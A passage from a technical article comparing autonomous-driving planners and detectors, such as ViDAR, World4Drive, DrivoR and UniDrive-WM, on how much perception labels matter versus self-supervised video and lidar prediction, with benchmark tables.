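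A more straightforward version of this idea made detection worse. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) fell from 44.1% without any forecasting to 40.2%. The encoder had learned to give all the positions along a line of sight nearly the same features, which are little use for telling a car at 20 metres from one at 30. Yang and colleagues therefore made the cells along each ray compete. If pⱼ is the network's estimate that cell j is occupied, the cell's weight is

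wⱼ = pⱼ · (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · … · (1 − pⱼ₋₁).

Three cells with estimates of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5 get weights of 0.1, 0.72 and 0.09, so the third cell counts for little because the second probably contains an object. Weighting the features this way raised the NDS to 47.6%. Predicting the future doesn't automatically produce features that a detector can use, even when the model predicts geometric data such as lidar.

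The table shows mAP for a larger BEVFormer, depending on how the network trained before its final training on boxes.

| Earlier training | Without ViDAR | With ViDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | 37.7 | 42.6 |
| Detecting objects in nuScenes | 41.5 | 45.8 |

Much of the first row's gain could come from extra training on driving images. ViDAR's 42.6% is more fairly compared with the 41.5% of the detector pretrained on nuScenes boxes. In that comparison, pretraining on lidar forecasting worked at least as well as pretraining on boxes. Doing both gave 45.8%, so the model seems to learn partly different things from each.

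ViDAR helped most when labels were scarce. It added 4.9 points with all the boxes, 6.5 with half of them and 7.3 with an eighth. The detector reached 39.4% with ViDAR and half the boxes, compared with 37.7% with all the boxes but no ViDAR. Labeling half the training boxes would take about 1,400 hours at the ten seconds per box assumed earlier.

Starting UniAD from a ViDAR encoder also improved its planning in an open-loop test, cutting its average path error from 1.12 to 0.91 metres and its collision rate from 0.27% to 0.23%. But ViDAR needs lidar recordings for pretraining, so it can't learn from YouTube video. Yang and colleagues also pretrained only on nuScenes, the same dataset that supplied the boxes, so their results don't show what hundreds of extra hours of unlabelled recordings would add.

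Newer work keeps this order of training but changes what the model predicts. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists two successors for lidar. AD-L-JEPA pretrains perception by predicting learned features instead of laser points, and AD-LiST-JEPA extends this to changes over time.

The choice of starting weights can greatly affect a planner's performance. Kirby trained the planner DrivoR from three sets of weights and got NAVSIM validation scores of 70.1 with random weights, 87.5 with weights pretrained on labelled photographs, and 90.0 with weights from the self-supervised DINOv2.

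### Keep detection as an extra task

A planner can also learn detection and prediction at the same time. *UniDrive-WM* (Xiong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that detects objects, plans a path, and then predicts the camera image that would result. The researchers switched off one task at a time, which gives a rare direct comparison of detection and image prediction. Path errors and collision rates in the table are for three seconds ahead.

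| Version | Path error, metres | Collisions, % | Detection mAP, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three tasks | 1.079 | 0.668 | 66.3 |
| Without image prediction | 1.130 | 0.746 | 64.2 |
| Without detection | 2.146 | 1.77 | – |

Removing detection doubles the path error and multiplies collisions by 2.6, while removing image prediction raises them by only 5% and 12%, respectively. Image prediction also improves the detector by two points.

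The gap probably exaggerates how much planners in general need detection. UniDrive-WM takes its encoder from an earlier planner, ORION, which passes perception features straight to a language model. Removing detection therefore removes something the rest of the design relies on, and a planner built around video from the start might lose much less. The benchmark, Bench2Drive, uses the CARLA simulator, which provides exact bounding boxes without manual annotation. Even the version without detection presumably used labels in training, because the planner trains with penalties like VAD's for coming too close to other road users or the edge of the road.

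Image prediction also helps only modestly in closed-loop driving. UniDrive-WM completed 56.4% of 220 short routes and ORION 54.6%, a difference of four routes.

*PerceptDrive* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) has no detection task and learns about the scene from other models. The researchers first trained a vision-language model on 1.4 million questions and answers about driving. They then added three groups of tokens and trained each to match a different frozen model: VGGT for geometry, V-JEPA 2 for the contents of the scene, and the video generator Wan 2.1 for motion. A planner with one front camera uses all three groups, and a small network sets their weights for each scene, giving geometry the most weight in turns and motion the most on straight roads.

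Training still uses annotations in two ways. VGGT was trained on depth labels, and some of the planner's training uses NAVSIM-style scores for safety, progress and comfort. The next table shows the planner with its components added one at a time.

| Component added | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2 | Uses path scores in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, imitation only | 86.9 | 84.6 | No |
| Forecast of future features | 87.5 | 85.4 | No |
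| Prediction of path scores | 88.6 | 87.1 | Yes |
| A loss that keeps the three kinds of knowledge distinct | 89.8 | 88.7 | No |
| Weights that depend on the scene | 90.4 | 90.2 | Yes |

On the first version of the benchmark, the steps that use path scores account for 1.7 of the 3.5 points gained, and the forecast accounts for 0.6. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain comes from aligning the planner with the benchmark's scoring. The imitation-only version already had the borrowed knowledge, so the table doesn't measure the full value of that knowledge. In a separate test, retraining without the motion model lowered the NAVSIM v2 score from 90.2 to 88.6.

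### Predict features and drop the perception labels

LAW, a planner from 2024, learns to predict the features of future camera images instead of the images themselves. It has versions trained with and without perception labels. *World4Drive* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares both with its own planner on nuScenes, using averages over three seconds.

| Planner | Perception labels | Path error, metres | Collisions, % |
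|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | Yes | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| LAW | Yes | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| LAW | No | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| World4Drive | Masks and depth from other models | 0.50 | 0.16 |

The two versions of LAW share an image backbone, so comparing them shows most clearly what the labels contribute. Without labels, the path error is 24% higher and the collision rate is 58% higher. The version without labels still follows the human path more closely than VAD, which is trained with labels.

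World4Drive closes most of the gap. It considers six possible manoeuvres for each command and predicts the features that would follow from each manoeuvre. In training, the manoeuvre whose predicted features are closest to the real future ones counts as correct, and a scoring network learns to pick it. On the road the future is unknown, so the planner uses the scoring network to choose a manoeuvre.

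Zheng and colleagues call World4Drive annotation-free because nobody labels its driving images by hand. It still uses object masks from Grounded-SAM and depth from Metric3D, so it isn't strictly label-free. Grounded-SAM also needs written prompts, so somebody has to decide which objects to look for.

Most of the drop in collisions seems to come from the masks. Adding the choice of manoeuvres to LAW without labels cut the path error from 0.61 to 0.55 metres and collisions from 0.30% to 0.25%. Adding depth cut the error further, to 0.51 metres, but raised collisions to 0.29%. Adding masks barely changed the error (0.50 metres) but lowered collisions to 0.16%. This fits the idea that a planner can copy a driver's path quite well without distinguishing a parked car from the road, but needs to tell them apart when the car is in the way. However, the usual validation scenes contain only about 6,000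 keyframes, so the drop from adding masks amounts to around eight collisions.

Feature prediction also matters. World4Drive without it, but with all its other components, had an error of 0.61 metres and a collision rate of 0.36%, which is worse than LAW without labels.

AD-E2E-JEPA needs no masks or depth. A frozen DINOv3 encoder, the successor to DINOv2, processes the images, and two small layers then reduce the number of patches by a factor of 16 and the values per patch from 1,024 to 256. A predictor learns to predict these compressed features from earlier frames and the car's movements. The compression layers could make this task trivial by giving every image the same features, so an extra loss forces the features to spread out.

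Zhu and colleagues then discarded the predictor, added a simple path network and trained everything to imitate human drivers. The resulting planner scored 85.4 on NAVSIM v2. The baseline, the same DINOv3 planner with random weights in the compression layers, scored 80.2. The 5.2-point gain therefore measures what predicting driving video added to an encoder already trained on unlabeled images, not how self-supervision compares with supervision. Most of the improvement came from staying on the road, as the share of plans that kept to the drivable area rose from 89.8% to 93.7%.

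In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues used the predictor to choose among 256 paths without training a policy. They picked the path whose predicted features were closest to those of the real camera image from four seconds later, which a car on the road would not have. The chosen paths ended four metres from the true position on average. They scored 84.1 without the checks that multiply the NAVSIM score, such as those for collisions and leaving the road, and 67.3 with them. The distance between two sets of features doesn't measure whether a path clips a parked car on the way.

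Without perception labels, a planner can do much better if it also imitates human drivers. Zhu and colleagues list a NAVSIM v2 score of 91.7 for WA-JEPA, which combines feature prediction with imitation and uses neither perception annotations nor path scores. Its pretraining alone used 64 GPUs. The same table gives WA-JEPA 88.0 under an earlier version of the scoring software that contained a bug, so older NAVSIM v2 scores need to be interpreted with care. Under that earlier version, Drive-JEPA, which uses annotations or path scores, scored 87.8 with fewer cameras.

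### Use labels only to score paths

DrivoR never learns to output boxes. It proposes 64 paths, and a separate network predicts six scores for each, the five in NAVSIM's formula plus one for driving direction. During training, Kirby compares these predictions with the scores that NAVSIM's software calculates for the same paths. The human driver's path enters through a separate loss,

L_path = minᵢ |pathᵢ − human path|,

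which corrects only the closest proposal and lets the other 63 differ from what the driver did.

That variety raised DrivoR's validation score from 80.1 with one proposal to 90.0 with 64. On the NAVSIM test set, DrivoR scored 93.1, and 94.6 after training on additional synthetic scenes, which is close to the human drivers' score of 94.8.

DrivoR still depends on annotated scenes because of how NAVSIM calculates the scores. *MORE* and *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) describe how NAVSIM moves the other road users along their recorded paths while the simulated car follows the proposed one. Checking whether the car would have hit a cyclist requires the cyclist's position and size throughout the next four seconds, and checking whether it would have crossed the kerb requires the kerb's location. Zhu and colleagues therefore group planners that learn from such scores with those that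 learn from perception labels.

With this method, one labelled box around a cyclist can help to score 64 different paths, most of which no driver took. Video alone can't provide these scores. But an unlabelled pushchair doesn't affect any of the scores, so DrivoR can learn that driving through one is safe.

The scores can also be hard to transfer to another benchmark. In *Driving on Memory* (2026), moving DrivoR to Bench2Drive meant replacing NAVSIM's simulated scores with simpler geometric ones. Camera-free versions of the planner then often chose to stand still. NAVSIM's formula illustrates why. A stationary car that passes every other check scores 7/12, or about 58 out of 100, while a moving car that passes the same checks and makes 80% progress scores 92. If a planner can't see the road and gives the moving path less than a 64% chance of avoiding a collision and staying on the road, standing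 still has the higher expected score. Changing how the camera-free planner selects paths raised its driving score only from 0.5 to 11.6. The same change didn't help the version with cameras, so the problem seems to be mostly that the planner scores paths without enough information.

### Train the video model to output depth and masks

Labels can also take the form of video. The generator in *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* learns from depth clips and object masks alongside ordinary clips. In a depth clip, the brightness or colour of each pixel can stand for distance, so the generator can learn from the clip as it does from any other video.

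The depth test measures the average relative error, |estimated − true| / true. An estimate of 22 metres for a car 20 metres away has an error of 0.1. Xiaomi's model had the best average result in its comparison. This measures how accurate the depth maps are, not whether learning to make them improved the model's driving.

Masks generated from written requests have a clear advantage over a detector's fixed class list because an engineer can ask for "the horse on the left" without adding a horse class. But the engineer has to know to ask for the horse, and the mask shows only the requested object, not everything in the road. A generated mask, like generated video, can also show a plausible shape in the wrong place.

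The Xiaomi team relies heavily on cloud software that automatically labels objects, lanes, signs and traffic lights in the company's own recordings. The team also added about 78,000 clips of rare events such as collisions, taken from simulators, video generators and public footage. These clips make up only 0.6% of the 12.6 million used for training.

### What engineers can do with a list of objects

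A planner can score well on NAVSIM and still be hard to check. Xiong and colleagues argue that models that only generate frames keep no structured description of the scene, which makes it difficult to enforce safety limits or answer questions such as what would happen if a pedestrian sped up.

With a list of objects, engineers can count mistakes. If annotators marked 1,000 pedestrians and the detector found 950, engineers can check whether most of the 50 misses happened at night. They can also use the list to write rules, but those rules aren't always good. The braking rule described earlier worked for most stationary obstacles but failed whenever the threat was moving.

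The detector's list of objects is perhaps most useful after a crash. Suppose a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour on a dry road hits a pedestrian. The car needs about 12 metres to brake to a stop, plus seven more if the system takes half a second to react. If the log records the first detection of the pedestrian at 15 metres, the detection came too late, but if it was at 40 metres, the fault probably lies in the forecast, the plan or the brakes. With a planner like VaVAM, the log would contain images, internal features and a path. Engineers could fit a readout to the features and might find the pedestrian there, but this wouldn't show that the planner had used the information.

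This is a strong argument for keeping a detector, but it applies less well to end-to-end systems than to older ones with separate modules. UniAD's planner, for example, can react to a car that is missing from the detector's list of objects, or hit one that was detected, so the list may not show what influenced the plan.

A detector's list of objects also omits whatever nobody labelled, and the count of misses omits it too. Suppose the test recordings also contain 20 people in wheelchairs whom the benchmark leaves out, and the detector misses them all. Its measured recall is still 95%, so engineers would not see the failure in the figures, and a braking rule based on the list would not brake for any of them.

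Video prediction trains on wheelchairs whenever they appear in the footage, but it may not teach the model much about them. In the Xiaomi team's driving data, 97.7% of clips show few people or none, according to automatically written captions, so anyone in a wheelchair would account for a tiny part of the training loss.

Lidar can partly make up for missing classes. A wheelchair reflects laser pulses whether or not the annotations include a class for it, and ViDAR forecasts which parts of space will be occupied without identifying the objects there. A braking rule could use forecasts like these alongside the detector's list of objects. Yang and colleagues didn't test this, and thin or distant objects would still be a problem.

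DrivoR's separate scores are another compromise. Engineers can use annotated scenes to check whether paths with a predicted 1% risk of collision lead to collisions about 1% of the time. They can also give safety more weight without retraining the planner. When Kirby did this, the car drove more safely and comfortably but made less progress. But a score doesn't identify the object that made a path dangerous, so it is less useful for explaining a crash.

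### Matching the method to the need

The choice depends on what a team lacks. The last column of the table is a judgement based on how the methods work, not on a direct test.

| Need | Combination | Evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small label budget | Forecast lidar, then train on boxes | With ViDAR, a detector did better with half the boxes than it otherwise did with all of them | More unlabelled driving should save more labels |
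| Rare objects | Generate clips from boxes and add them to the detector's training data | Clips from M4World taught a detector to find most lorries carrying trees | Add an obstacle check that needs no classes, for objects nobody thought of |
| New cities | Continue training on local video, then label a small local sample | No direct test; ViDAR's gains grew as boxes became scarcer, but within the same cities | Video can teach local appearance, but counting local misses takes local labels |
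| Auditing | Run a detector beside the planner and log the scores of its paths | A rule using UniAD's detections avoided most stationary obstacles but no moving ones | The detector is worth its cost even if the planner doesn't need it |
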